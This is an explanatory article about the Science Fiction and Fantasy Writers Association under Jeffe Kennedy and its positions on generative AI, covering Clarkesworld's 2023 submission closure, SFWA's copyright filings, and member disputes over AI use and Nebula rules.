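# Jeffe Kennedy and SFWA on generative AI and writers' livelihoods

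## SFWA, its president and the AI-written stories of early 2023

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) is a US nonprofit for people who write science fiction, fantasy and related genres for money. In 2023 and 2024, while the novelist Jeffe Kennedy was its president, SFWA took public positions on generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. Its board published a statement on 13 June 2023 and sent a letter to the US Copyright Office on 30 October. The board argued that companies should ask, credit and pay authors whose books they use to build such software, and that AI-written text was already hurting magazines and working writers. The best-known evidence for the second claim is from February 2023, when *Clarkesworld*, a leading magazine in the field, stopped accepting stories because chatbots had written so many of the new submissions.

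### SFWA and its president

SFWA dates from 1965 and has been a tax-exempt charity since 2013, according to its public newsletter, *Quark* (2024). The purposes listed in its bylaws (SFWA, 2022) include working to "inform, support, promote, defend, and advocate for" genre writers and defending their interests within the publishing industry. Much of this work concerns money. Shortly before Kennedy took office, SFWA was pressing Disney to pay authors. Kennedy's predecessor as president, the novelist Mary Robinette Kowal, wrote in her farewell letter that settling one novelist's complaint had revealed more than twenty other writers and over a hundred titles that were affected.

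Under SFWA's *Membership Requirements*, a Full member must have earned at least US$1,000 in total from science fiction, fantasy or related work in English, and an Associate member at least US$100. Both groups nominate and vote for the Nebula Awards, SFWA's annual prizes, but only Full members elect the board. Editors, agents, librarians and others who work alongside writers can join as Affiliates. SFWA used to require publication in certain venues. The earnings rule took effect in March 2022 after members voted on it. When SFWA (2022) invited applications under the new rule, Kennedy praised a system that "embraces the myriad mediums and career paths" of people in the genre. At the 12 cents a word that *Clarkesworld* paid in 2023, a single story of 8,400 words would qualify its author for Full membership.

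SFWA's board has nine volunteer members: the president, vice-president, secretary, chief financial officer and five directors-at-large. All serve two-year terms that begin on 1 July. The president chairs the board, represents SFWA to other organisations and issues its publications with the board's advice. As a charity, SFWA may not make lobbying for legislation a substantial part of its work. Most of its texts on AI carry the board's name. Kennedy led the board that issued them, but that does not mean she wrote them, so only what she said or signed herself is reliable evidence of her own opinions.

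Kennedy writes fantasy romance and has won a RITA, an award for romance fiction. She explained on her blog that she kept her books out of the Nebulas throughout her presidency because a nomination could look like a conflict of interest. Another post on her site expresses concern about a cover designer who was offering discounts to authors who would accept AI-generated art.

Kennedy was president during the *Clarkesworld* episode and when the board produced both of its 2023 texts. Her first term began on 1 July 2021, according to File 770's *SFWA Elects New Officers* (2021), and SFWA's board list (2023) shows her continuing from 1 July 2023. She resigned on 1 August 2024, after more than seven years on the board, for reasons unrelated to AI. SFWA (2024) records that the vice-president, Chelsea Mueller, succeeded her and resigned two weeks later, Anthony Eichenlaub then filled the post, and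 members elected Kate Ristau in a special election in October. Ristau was still president after the 2025 election, according to Locus' *SFWA 2025 Election Results* (2025).

### How developers train a model on books

The chatbots that troubled the magazines run on large language models (LLMs). To build one, developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make that token slightly more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and further training turns it into a chatbot that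 follows instructions. To produce a story, it repeatedly picks a likely next token and adds it to the text, which takes seconds or minutes for several thousand words.

Much of the training text comes from web pages. Books also attract developers because they are long, professionally edited, and sustain a plot or an argument over hundreds of pages. Most modern novels are under copyright, however, and some of the copies came from pirate collections. In *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers, Writers*, the novelist Sue Burke (2024) reports that at least one of her own books was used for training from a pirated copy. Developers can technically train on a book without asking its author or paying for the text, and this is the basis of SFWA's first complaint.

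### Open submissions

Magazines with open submissions consider short stories from anyone, without an agent or prior contact. Writers fill in a short web form with their name, email address, story title and word count, add a brief cover letter and attach the story. Many literary magazines outside the genre charge about $3 or open only for short periods. Most science fiction magazines don't charge, following a rule of thumb that Burke quotes and writers call Yog's Law: money flows towards the author. Jason Sanford, a journalist who covers science fiction, told Burke that fees or postal submissions would lock out writers in developing countries, writers on low incomes and some disabled writers.

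Sheila Williams, the editor of *Asimov's Science Fiction*, opens every submission herself. She wrote in *CHAT GPT and Me* (2024) that she goes through about seven hundred stories a month to find the six or so she can buy. *Clarkesworld*, a monthly that Neil Clarke founded in 2006, has a team of first readers and normally received about 1,100 stories a month before AI-written stories began to arrive. The odds for a writer are similar there. In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) counted 14,805 submissions for 2025, of which 179, or 1.2%, got as far as a second reading.

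Writers cannot make a living at these rates. A 5,000-word story at 12 cents a word brings in $600, and Burke, who has sold to both magazines, says she has never earned anything near the minimum wage from short fiction. The effort of writing a story had always put some limit on how many people submitted one, but a chatbot let people try for the same $600 with a few minutes' work.

### The closure of *Clarkesworld*

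Clarke had dealt with a small amount of cheating for years. In *A Concerning Trend*, a blog post of 15 February 2023, Clarke (2023) dated the rise in cheating to the early days of the pandemic, when people began sending him other writers' stories under their own names. Later they ran the stolen text through rewriting programs. One such submission in 2021 was a mangled version of a story that the magazine *If* had printed in 1956. He banned anyone he caught, and the cheating was only a nuisance until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

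Press reports of what followed mix several counts. The first is the number of people Clarke banned each month. Fast Company Middle East's *A science fiction magazine closed submissions after being bombarded with stories* (2023) gives figures from his charts of fewer than 25 a month before October 2022, 50 in December, just under 120 in January 2023, and more than 500 in February with a week of the month left. Clarke made clear in a note, reproduced in Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*, that these bans cover plagiarists as well as people who sent in chatbot text.

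Clarke closed the submission form on 20 February, after more than fifty machine-written stories arrived before noon. He told Kotaku's *AI Forgeries Are Messing With The Sci-Fi World* (2023) that he could either "play whack-a-mole all day" or close submissions and work on the real stories he already had. In an NPR interview, preserved in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023), he said that 1,200 submissions had arrived that month by then, of which 700 were legitimate and 500 were machine-written. The machine-written share was therefore about 42%.

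A third figure, 38%, comes from the blog post five days earlier and is the share of February's submissions up to then that had ended in a ban. Kotaku wrongly applied it to the whole year so far. Comparing it with the later numbers, though, gives an idea of how fast machine-written stories were arriving. SCIFI.radio, describing the chart in the original post, put the bans at nearly 350 by 15 February. If those were 38% of submissions, the magazine had received roughly 900 stories by then and about 300 more over the next five days, of which around 150 would have been machine-written. The estimate is rough because it treats each ban as one story, but it fits Clarke's forecast that machine-written stories would outnumber the rest by the end of the month.

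At 42%, readers had to open five worthless files for every seven real ones. About sixty stories arrived each day, compared with 37 or so in a normal month, while the number of real stories had hardly changed. None of the machine-written stories came close to publication. Clarke later described the plot of a typical one for Intelligencer's *The Internet’s AI Slop Problem Is Only Going to Get Worse*. Some time after 2250, the Earth's environment is collapsing and only three scientists can save it. The story describes each scientist in a paragraph, then says they have solved the problem. A practised reader can reject such a story quickly, but still has to open it and watch for awkward stories that are the real work of new writers. Clarke described the whole thing to Quartz as a "quantity problem".

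All these counts rest on Clarke's judgement. He refused to explain how he recognised the stories because he did not want to help the senders, so nobody outside the magazine could check the figure of 500. The true number may well have been higher, since he thought it likely that he had already rejected some machine-written stories as ordinary submissions and had let doubtful cases go without a ban.

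### Who sent the stories, and why detectors did not help

Clarke's explanation was that the senders wanted money. People with online followings were telling their audiences that ChatGPT could earn them quick cash, and sharing lists of magazines to try. The lists favoured magazines that, like *Clarkesworld*, paid well and never closed to submissions. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) collected tweets in which he said that the senders came from outside the science fiction community and that "side hustle" experts were driving them. He came to see many of the senders as victims too. He told Burke that the promoters know the scheme does not work and want views for their videos or buyers for their courses.

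Many people suggested that Clarke use an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. He had tried every one he knew of and found them easy to fool. They also flagged human work as machine-written, and running them on every submission would have cost more than he thought any short-fiction magazine could afford. One company sold detection and also offered a tool to help authors avoid it. At *Asimov's*, Williams consults a couple of detection sites only to check a suspicion she already has, and she finds that their results differ from each other and sometimes from her own judgment.

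The other remedies would have hurt honest writers. A submission fee would have driven them away. Most of the fake submissions came from three countries, but Clarke would not name them because good writers lived there too and he did not want a regional ban. He also did not want to buy only from authors he already knew. He told Quartz that the genre finds its new writers through short fiction, and that a magazine that stopped looking for them would stagnate. In his blog post, he worried about "barriers for new and international authors", for whom a first sale can mean SFWA membership.

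Clarke had changed the magazine's contracts to forbid generative AI in November 2022, before the flood of AI-written submissions, because he did not know where the programs' output came from and believed that image generators were almost certainly copying artists' work. Williams raised the practical problem that nobody could yet say who owned a chatbot's story, so a contract with the person who submitted it might be worthless.

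Other editors had the same problem to varying degrees. Total submissions to *Asimov's* rose from 712 in December to 899 in January and 1,088 in February, compared with about 700 in an ordinary month. If the whole excess was machine-written, it made up about 36% of February's submissions, a little less than at *Clarkesworld*. Williams kept submissions open. Several of the stories she received had the same title, "The Last Hope". She was sure that no experienced editor would mistake such work for a person's. That was a fair judgement of what she was reading in 2023, but it looked less secure by 2026, when magazines published AI-written stories and had to withdraw them. Burke also names *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* and *Flash Fiction Online* among the early targets.

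At first, magazines that opened to submissions only for short periods avoided the AI-written stories. Clarke correctly predicted that this would not last. Uncanny Magazine's editorial *The Uncanny Valley* reports that the magazine received 2,800 stories during one later two-week opening and calls AI "a big reason" for the number.

### Reopening

*Clarkesworld* could not stay closed to submissions for long. Clarke told MetaStellar, in *Clarkesworld swamped by AI spam, temporary stops accepting submissions*, that it kept few accepted stories in reserve. He quietly reopened submissions in mid-March 2023, after about a month, with a new step in the submission software, which he writes himself.

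In a May 2025 post, Clarke explained how his screening system works. An automated check, whose criteria he keeps secret and often changes, sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads, not the first readers. He bans the sender only when he is certain. If he is "only 99% convinced", he rejects the story and flags the author for closer attention next time. Stories caught by mistake return to the main queue after a delay of a few hours to a couple of weeks, and he has bought and published some of them. *Asimov's* closed for a few days in April 2023 so he could upgrade its system, which now flags suspicious stories for Williams to judge.

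The check moves the reading of doubtful submissions from the team to Clarke, without reducing the total. He describes the result as a substantial addition to his own work. He says the magazine has since come through much worse surges than the one that made it close submissions, and that submissions are still open and free to anyone.

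## What SFWA and Kennedy argued

Clarke could protect one magazine with software he wrote himself, but SFWA's board wanted principles for the whole trade. It set them out in three texts in 2023: a statement to writers and publishers in June, a letter to the US Copyright Office in October, and a second filing there by December. Kennedy's own remarks, mostly from her blog and podcast, are shorter, less formal, and more about the craft of writing than the law.

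### The June 2023 statement

SFWA's *Current Statement on AI/ML Use* offered guidelines, which the board warned were not legal advice because nobody had yet established how copyright applied to the technology. Its four principles were that creators must be paid for the use of their work, that they must be credited for their contributions, that their unpublished work must stay private, and that genre publishing is a business with norms that people in it should respect.

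The SFWA board argued that AI products can seem to make art only because they incorporate the work of creative people, and said it had seen "no real recognition of this debt". It asked legislators, regulators and technologists to make sure that creative workers are paid for work used to train AI systems, or that their work is left out. The board presented this as an old SFWA cause, citing the organization's efforts on J.R.R. Tolkien's behalf and its campaign against Disney. However, a law that required payment to authors but not their consent would satisfy the principle as worded.

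Under the principle of credit, the board asked that developers disclose what they train on, so that authors can check whether their rights have been respected. It also applied the principle to writers who use generative AI. SFWA's policy is that a written work must credit everyone who contributed to it, unless a contract provides otherwise, and magazines usually want to know about co-authors too. Because an LLM has learned from thousands of authors whom its user cannot name, the board did not see how text from an LLM could meet the requirement.

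This argument only works if the writers whose texts were used in training count as contributors to the output. Human novelists also learn from many books without listing their authors as collaborators, so anyone who thinks the two kinds of learning are alike will reject it. The board also had a more practical reason, which was that it had seen demonstrations in which AI tools appeared to return passages from published works, and it knew of no safeguard that would always prevent this. A writer who pastes in such a passage could unknowingly publish someone else's sentences. The board urged authors to avoid this risk "as a matter of self-protection", which is sound advice even for people who don't accept the point about co-authors.

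The privacy principle covers manuscripts and the private forums where writers exchange drafts. Once someone pastes a text into an outside website, the author loses control of it, whatever the site promises. The site's owner may train a model on it or leak it, and a leak could make an unsold story harder to sell. The board applied this warning to AI detectors, since an editor who checks a story has to give it to the detector's owner. Clarke had rejected detectors because they were inaccurate and expensive. SFWA added that editors should use them only with the author's fully informed consent, and that authors should be told about significant false positives, data breaches or training on their work and have a way to seek redress. Taken literally, this would apply even to Williams's occasional checks at *Asimov's*.

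The board was more tentative about business norms. Some magazines had banned work that was AI-written, AI-developed or AI-assisted, but those labels had no agreed meaning. The board asked magazines to state their terms clearly and forgive honest mistakes, and asked writers to be candid about the tools they had used. It promised to propose common definitions with the help of a new Emerging Technology Committee.

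The board also told SFWA's staff and volunteers to avoid "seeking out and intentionally using" generative AI for anything SFWA produced, internal or public, except to discuss the technology as part of its educational work. The board reasoned that SFWA should not profit from the misappropriation of other creators' work. The wording allows for people who unknowingly use an AI feature in ordinary office software, and the board admitted that the line was less clear than it would have liked.

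### The October 2023 letter

In August 2023 the Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, asked the public for comments on AI. SFWA's board and Legal Affairs Committee replied on 30 October. In a cover note, SFWA (2023) told members that it knew their opinions varied widely, but that policymakers had to hear about the damage to fiction markets. The full letter is in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* on Writer Beware, an SFWA-sponsored blog about publishing scams. The letter's tone is regretful, and the board said it could not "yet speak in favor" of using AI in the business of making art.

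SFWA's argument about fairness compares how AI developers treat writers with how they treat their other suppliers. Developers pay hardware manufacturers, electricity companies, data centre owners and researchers, and they follow the licences on free software. But they neither paid the writers who supplied the text nor asked their permission. The board said the companies were treating authors' rights as "a mere externality", a cost that a business leaves other people to bear. This is a strong moral argument, but it does not settle the legal question, because the US doctrine of fair use permits some copying of protected work without permission or payment.

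To describe the harm, the board compared the mass submissions to magazines with a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that real visitors cannot get through. The comparison works because rejecting a machine-written story takes longer than producing one, and editors have to open every file in case it is a real writer's work. Unlike most such attackers, the senders did not want to shut anything down, but the effect on an editor's queue is much the same. *Clarkesworld* had already closed for a month, and the board feared that other magazines would stop taking unsolicited stories for good.

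Novelists had told SFWA about a similar problem on Amazon, where AI-generated books were crowding out their own. Some were counterfeits carrying the names of established authors. SFWA's letter also described a slower harm, in which a reader who buys a bad machine-written book by an unknown author becomes less willing to try another unknown author. The board gave no figures for lost sales, so this part of its case rests on members' reports and its own reasoning.

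The same reasoning is behind the claim that new and marginalized authors lose most. Established novelists have readers who search for them by name and editors who know their work, but beginners depend on an editor opening a stranger's story or a customer taking a chance, and a flood of bad text discourages both. The board offered no separate evidence for marginalized writers, but Clarke's refusal to ban submissions from whole countries shows how a magazine's defences could hurt writers who had done nothing wrong.

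The board also raised a legal risk. People had deliberately used AI to produce unauthorised sequels and prequels, and others may accidentally publish AI-generated text that infringes a stranger's copyright. The board overreached a little in calling the settings of science fiction and fantasy books "uniquely copyrightable". Copyright protects the way an author expresses an imagined world, but anyone may use the general idea of that world.

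Most of these harms come from bad writing in large quantities, but SFWA's claim to permission and payment does not depend on AI stories staying bad. The board argued that if AI fiction became acceptable to readers, that would be "wholly because of the copyrighted material" inside the systems, and developers would owe authors for a product that was competing with them. "Wholly" is too strong, since engineering and out-of-copyright books also contribute.

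### The four proposals, applied to one novel

The board agreed that AI-generated work should not be copyrightable, but noted that this had not stopped the flood of such work. It therefore made four proposals. Their effects can be illustrated with a 100,000-word novel in which an LLM wrote 5,000 words and the author wrote the rest.

The first proposal would require authors to disclose to publishers and readers any AI contribution that contains more than a trivial amount of creative expression. Five thousand words of narrative would clearly qualify. The board argued that readers who want human writing should know what they are buying, and that publishers should not be tricked into buying text that the supposed author may have no right to sell.

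Next, the author would estimate the AI's share when registering the copyright, in this case 5%. The Copyright Office would have to trust the figure. The letter concedes that there is no easy way to tell a book that is 5% machine-written from one that is 95%. The board wanted the estimate for that reason. A researcher can trace a passage borrowed from an old public-domain book to an earlier edition, but can't do the same for newly generated text.

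The third proposal is much harsher. Before the AI text could form part of a registration, someone would have to prove a licence or legal right to all the data that trained the model. The board compared this to commercial software, whose makers must track the licence for every component. Our novelist almost certainly could not prove this, because developers do not publish complete lists of their training data. The novel would then count as "presumptively infringing on the copyright of unknown authors". The presumption applies to a work "incorporating AI", so it appears to cover the whole book, including the 95,000 words the author wrote herself. It therefore no longer matters much whether AI wrote 5% of the book or 95%. She could avoid the problem by rewriting the 5,000 AI-generated words herself.

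The last proposal concerns a collective licence, under which one organisation grants rights to many authors' work at once. The board would accept one only if it were voluntary and limited to authors who had opted in. If the developer had trained the model entirely on work by such authors, the novel would pass, although its 5,000 machine-written words would still have no copyright of their own. If the licence covered every author who had not objected, the board would treat it as no licence at all.

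These rules would put much of the burden on the novelist, although the developer chose the training data. They would also reward silence, because an author who never mentioned the 5,000 words would avoid every requirement unless somebody could prove the text came from a machine. A commenter on Writer Beware likewise said that only honest people were likely to follow the rules. The strongest argument for the board's position is that if publishers could not safely buy text from unlicensed models, writers would want licensed ones, and developers would have a commercial reason to ask authors for permission.

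### The reply on fair use

SFWA's second filing came to wider notice in December 2023 through TorrentFreak, a news site about copyright and piracy. It replied to comments the Copyright Office had already received, quoting Meta, OpenAI and others by docket number. The board and the Legal Affairs Committee signed it, as they had the October letter. That letter had described harms and proposed rules for registration, while the reply is almost entirely about fair use and disputes the developers' arguments one at a time.

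AI developers named collections such as Books3 but did not explain how the books had got into them. SFWA argued that there is no legitimate way to get the plain text of most published books for free, so somebody must have made an unauthorised copy that a person could also read. Many science fiction magazines, however, put their stories online for anyone, and the board thought AI companies were exploiting that generosity. It quoted the novelist N. K. Jemisin, who had told the Office that if companies were going to take her work, "I see no reason to continue sharing my work with the public". The board feared that many authors would put their work behind paywalls and that human readers would lose out.

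US law lists four factors for judging fair use, and the board concentrated on the fourth, the effect on the market for the work. Meta had argued that new works which compete with old ones without copying them do no harm that the law recognises. The Authors Alliance, another group that had commented, had said that a reader who wants a particular book is unlikely to turn to ChatGPT instead. The board replied that both had misunderstood the complaint. It said writers were already dealing with a flood of trash that kept human work from reaching editors and readers, and were not afraid of "brilliant computer creations". As a result, it wrote, "Readers will lose books they never knew they needed." A few paragraphs later, however, the board did raise replacement as a concern, pointing to image generators replacing illustrators and predicting equivalent harm to writers before long.

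SFWA also claimed that unlicensed training destroys a market in which authors could license their work. Meta had said that deals with individual rightsholders would cover only a minuscule part of the data it needed. It had illustrated how models learn with a sentence about Susan's aunt planting a flower. SFWA answered with "Frodo and Gandalf faced the Balrog in Moria." A model can learn "flower" from almost any text, but it learns about the Balrog from Tolkien or from people writing about Tolkien. Tolkien's books may be a tiny fraction of the data, but they are the part his fans would pay for. The example is good evidence that some authors' work has a price. It is less convincing for an unknown author, and a model could learn a fair amount about Moria from reviews and fan sites.

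The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned of royalties of "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". The board replied that nobody knew the price because nobody had negotiated one. It added that a company would get no sympathy for saying it needed too much electricity or flour to pay for it. Everyone accepts that a power company may charge for electricity, but the board was assuming that authors may charge for training, which is the point in dispute in the fair use debate. The board was more convincing when it said that developers should try an opt-in licence before calling it unworkable. If the terms were poor, authors would stay out and the developer would have to offer more.

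The reply is more accommodating than the letter in some respects. The board accepted that scholars may use AI to study collections of books, and it objected to any blanket ruling on whether training is fair use. It said royalties should not be prohibitively expensive and that some authors would gladly give their work away. But it would not compromise on the author's right to say "no, my work may not be used in this way", and it said questions about how, when and how much money "all come later".

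SFWA's emphasis on consent, credit and payment shifted over the six months. Campaigners often shorten such demands to "consent, credit and compensation", but SFWA did not use that slogan in any of the three texts. In June, it treated payment and credit as principles in their own right and raised consent mainly in connection with unpublished manuscripts. By October, it treated a licence's validity as dependent on consent. It also complained about payment, though none of the four proposals expressly dealt with it, and labels on AI text and records of training data had largely replaced credit. In the reply, SFWA put consent first, left payment to negotiation, and briefly mentioned attribution as a condition on which many authors might share their work for free.

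SFWA seems to have published no major statement on AI in 2024. The board statement in Locus' *SFWA Statement* (2024) is about writers in conflict areas, and after the resignations that August, SFWA had other matters to deal with. AI came up again in the later disputes over the Nebula rules. SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026) reports more than 1,900 responses to a survey on LLM use. The page with the June 2023 statement now has a notice saying it is under revision.

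### Kennedy in her own words

Kennedy was never very worried about competition from machines. In a podcast note that appears to date from 2022, she compared AI art with the "clip-art crisis" of the early 1990s and promised to explain why she did not expect AI to replace humans creatively. In March 2023, the group blog SFF Seven, to which she contributes, spent a week on the subject. Her co-blogger Danielle Hill argued in *AI Art vs. Human Art* (2023) that artists should be able to choose whether AI companies learn from their work, and another contributor was already experimenting with a program for writing novels. In her own brief post, Kennedy wrote that her opinions "boil down to my conviction that nothing can replace human creativity" and referred readers to the essays that SFWA was collecting. The rest of the post was about her novel *Rogue Familiar*, which was late and which she was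 writing with "No AI involved."

Kennedy (2023) expressed her worry about the cover designer's discount for AI art in *First Cup of Coffee June 12 2023*, a podcast episode she released the day before the board's statement. The worry is broadly consistent with her earlier optimism, because a machine can take an illustrator's work without being as creative if authors will accept a cheaper cover. Like SFWA, she seems to have said little in public about AI during 2024.

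Kennedy was much blunter a year after leaving office. In *First Cup of Coffee*, Kennedy (2025) said, "You shouldn't be using generative AI at all to write your books," and rejected the defence that an author had used it only for editing. This went further than the 2023 statement, in which the board asked writers to be cautious and candid, and her reasons were different too. She read out a post by a romance writer who had hoped that AI would produce commercial novels quickly and leave time for more personal work, but who found that repairing the drafts took longer than writing them. Kennedy sympathised because she had once planned to write a quick romance to pay for what she considered her real career, and that had not worked either. She told listeners that there are no shortcuts and that writers should learn the craft.

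In the same episode, Kennedy objected to careless accusations. The novelist Victoria Aveyard had said publicly that AI had written a traditionally published book, without naming the book or giving evidence. Kennedy worked out which book it was in about two minutes but refused to name it because she had no evidence either. She shared other writers' concern that such vague claims lead to witch hunts.

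Kennedy had just faced a false accusation of her own. The distributor Findaway Voices had decided that the audiobook of her novel *Strange Familiar* had a "digital narrator". A person had narrated it, but the company would only let her resubmit the book under the wrong label. She and the narrator wrote to the company, which took more than a week to correct the mistake, and she learned that it had flagged quite a few other narrators that week. The 2023 board had asked for a means of redress in cases like this, but Kennedy got redress only by persisting.

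In June 2026, Kennedy (2026) said in *First Cup of Coffee* that models such as ChatGPT were "getting dumber" because they now trained on an internet full of their own output. She cited a new study without naming it, and said the results were worse than they had been six months or a year earlier, but gave no figures for the decline. "Garbage in, garbage out" is a fair rule for any statistical model, but new models need not be worse than old ones, because developers can filter the data they collect and keep using text gathered before chatbots were common.

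Kennedy also predicted that companies would have to pay writers for new material once they had filled the internet with their own text. That could happen even if models keep improving, since developers may want new human prose for other reasons, but it depends on how much of it the courts let them use without paying.

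## How members and the genre community responded

SFWA's members disagreed about AI from the start. Early in 2023 SFWA collected links to what they had written about it. File 770 (2023) had linked to the page by 3 March, less than two weeks after *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions. By late August the page listed more than sixty essays, videos and social media threads. SFWA said these were not its official view and asked readers to give them "respectful contemplation".

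The titles alone show how far apart the contributors were. Colt Leasure wrote "I don't and won't let AI write my fiction for me", and Susan Kaye Quinn wrote about the dangers of AI for artists of all kinds. John Daulton wrote about using ChatGPT for blogs and marketing, and Benjamin X. Wretlind about using AI to name the species in an invented world. In its June statement, SFWA acknowledged that members had "diverse opinions about how best to compensate writers", but this understated the division. The board assumed that everyone wanted writers to be paid and disagreed only about the method, but members also disagreed about whether writers should use the tools at all.

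### Calls for a firmer line

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Poetry Association (SFPA), a separate organisation, took a much harder position than SFWA's board. In a May 2024 vote of 168 members, 69% supported a complete ban on AI, 25% a limited ban and 7% neither (SFPA, 2024). About 94% therefore wanted some kind of ban, though the members who felt most strongly were probably the most likely to vote. SFPA now refuses any poem or artwork made wholly or partly with a generative tool, and such work cannot win its awards.

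SFPA's main argument, like SFWA's, was that it could not support tools "built on the exploitation of other people's creative work" without consent or payment. But its ban also covers tools trained on work that creators willingly sold, which SFPA acknowledged some companies were trying to build. Consent and payment were therefore not its only concerns. SFPA began its statement by declaring support for human talent, which suggests that it wanted to honour work by people, regardless of what a tool was trained on.

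A complete ban is hard to apply because ordinary writing software now has generative features. SFPA addressed this in a June 2024 clarification. Poets may use a checker that highlights spelling or grammar mistakes, but not one that rewrites the sentence, and they may not ask a chatbot for a detailed outline. SFPA named features of Grammarly, ProWritingAid and AutoCrit that break the rule. It also told poets who used only the permitted features to read the terms of use, in case the company was training AI on their drafts.

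SFWA's board had left such decisions to each magazine in 2023. Nineteen months after the poets' vote, the board adopted almost the same rule for the Nebulas.

### Writers and editors who accepted AI tools

The online magazine MetaStellar, by contrast, allowed AI-assisted submissions in 2023 and explained why in *Yes, you can submit AI-assisted stories to us*. Its editor, Maria Korolov, and two colleagues, one of them an affiliate member of SFWA, argued that readers care whether a story is good, not how the author produced it. They also wanted to support contributors who struggled with English or writer's block, even if AI had drafted entire scenes.

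They argued on practical grounds that nobody could enforce a ban fairly. They noted that OpenAI's own detector caught only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. At those rates, it would have flagged 130 of *Clarkesworld*'s 500 machine-written stories and 63 of its 700 human-written ones, so about a third of its flags would have been wrong.

Korolov and her colleagues also asked whether AI was more like steroids in sport or synthesizers in music. An athlete who takes steroids cheats the other athletes, but few people think a synthesizer player cheats violinists. The editors leaned towards the synthesizer comparison because, outside competitions, "writing is not a competitive sport". But writing for a magazine is more competitive than they suggested. MetaStellar paid 8 cents a word for a limited number of stories, so an AI-assisted story could take another writer's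 place.

The editors illustrated the article with Adobe Firefly, an image generator, and said that Adobe trained it only on licensed images and paid the artists. That would have satisfied SFWA's principle of payment, but SFPA later named Firefly as an example of the tools it had banned. MetaStellar was further from SFWA on disclosure. It asked authors how they had written a story only if it planned to enter the story in a competition with rules on AI. The magazine soon dropped this policy, and by April 2025 the *Metastellar (Originals)* entry in The Grinder, a database of fiction markets, listed AI submissions as "Not Allowed".

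Some SFWA members described their own experiments with generative AI. Charon Dunn, who had just joined under the new earnings rule, contributed a post called "Disco Doesn't Suck – And Neither Does AI Art". In a comment at File 770 that appears to be hers, she says she spent a day making a cover model with an image generator. She found it laborious, though less work than painting one.

LaShawn Wanak, who edits the magazine *GigaNotoSaurus*, tried the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking program, and wrote about it in Uncanny Magazine's *The Good, the Bad, and the AI*. The assistant turned her notes into a newsletter much faster than she could have, and added a warm closing paragraph that sounded like her but wasn't based on anything in her notes. She could see how it would help people who had little time or feared the blank page. Then she asked ChatGPT for a story about dancing crows. The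 first attempt was bland, but a second, in the style of Neil Gaiman, had imagery good enough to tempt her to use it.

Wanak concluded that presenting such a passage as her own would be plagiarism and decided not to pay for the assistant. Her example supports SFWA's point about credit better than the board's argument did, because she knew whose style she had borrowed.

She also worried that writers who chose to use AI would be "absolutely vilified by their peers". The novelist S. B. Divya experienced some of this in May 2023, after she used Twitter to promote Story Engine, a feature of the AI fiction-writing program Sudowrite. SFWA's collection includes a video of Divya with James Yu, one of Sudowrite's founders. Her posts drew heavy criticism, and on 22 May she announced that she was leaving Twitter, according to File 770's *Pixel Scroll 5/23/23* (2023). Three weeks later SFWA's board asked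 writers to be candid about the technology they used, but the reaction to Divya's candor had given other writers a reason to keep quiet.

### Doubts about the alarm and the remedy

Other writers thought their colleagues were overreacting. In *The Future of the Writing Business*, Bruce Bethke (2023) half-jokingly compared their complaints with the protests of the 1820s, when people said Irish immigrants would take their jobs. Workers have often blamed newcomers unfairly, but immigrants, unlike generative AI, earn wages and spend them. The comparison also leaves out SFWA's main complaint, that generative AI is built from writers' work without payment.

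John Scalzi, a former SFWA president, published "OMG is the AI coming for my job?!?!?!" three days after *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions. The title makes fun of the panic, but he took the magazines' problem seriously. The forum post *Some thoughts worth reading on AI, writing & publishing* (2023) quotes his discussion of why it had hit science fiction so hard. Ada Hoffmann, who has two essays in SFWA's collection, was undecided. In *Welcoming (Or Not) Our New AI Overlords*, she thought reforms might work, the hype might pass, or writing might change without putting most writers out of a job.

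An editor at the online magazine Strange Horizons told writers that the magazine was handling AI "pretty much the same as always", by looking for good writing. The editor had noticed writers worrying that a machine's story would beat theirs and that someone would falsely accuse them of using AI. Stricter checks might reduce the first fear but would worsen the second.

The novelist Cory Doctorow objected to the remedy, arguing that stronger copyright mostly serves publishers and platforms. A right to refuse AI training helps an author only if she can keep it, and a large publisher can require her to give it up in the contract. SFWA's dispute with Disney supports his argument, because those writers had contracts that entitled them to royalties and still had to fight for the money.

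SFWA's insistence on opt-in licences answers only part of this objection, because a publisher could still press the author to agree. SFWA seems to have recognised the problem by the time of its *Advocacy Corner* (2026), where it promised members help with contracts, including examples of strong and weak clauses on AI.

Doctorow thought machine-written text could do harm. *Plausible Sentence Generators* (Doctorow, 2023) describes what happens to letters of reference once a chatbot can write them in seconds. Students ask for more of them, professors find it harder to refuse, and recipients use another chatbot to summarise them. A letter used to carry weight partly because someone had taken the trouble to write it, which is no longer a safe assumption. Much the same had happened to short story submissions.

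### The Nebula rules of December 2025

The division returned under Kate Ristau's presidency. Members were already nominating works for the Nebulas when she announced new rules on 19 December 2025, in SFWA's *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025). A work written wholly with an LLM could not compete, but one whose author had used an LLM for only part of the process remained eligible. SFWA would ask finalists about their use of LLMs before publishing the ballot, then share their answers with voters.

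Explaining the revision, vice-president Anthony Eichenlaub said the rules committees had discussed at length how to tell a poem from a very short story, and had decided to leave it to the voters. He said "Trust the voters" was much of their philosophy. That approach works better for poems than for AI, because voters can read a piece and decide whether it is a poem, but they have to take the author's word about how it was written.

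Jason Sanford (2025), in *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage*, pointed out that each category normally has six finalists, so every partly machine-written finalist would keep out a story by a person, even if nobody voted for it in the end. He also found a loophole that would let someone have an LLM write a whole story, change a few words, and truthfully say that the LLM had not written all of it. Sanford didn't think LLMs were good enough for such a story to reach the ballot, but he objected because the rule made the practice look legitimate, and he was reconsidering his membership.

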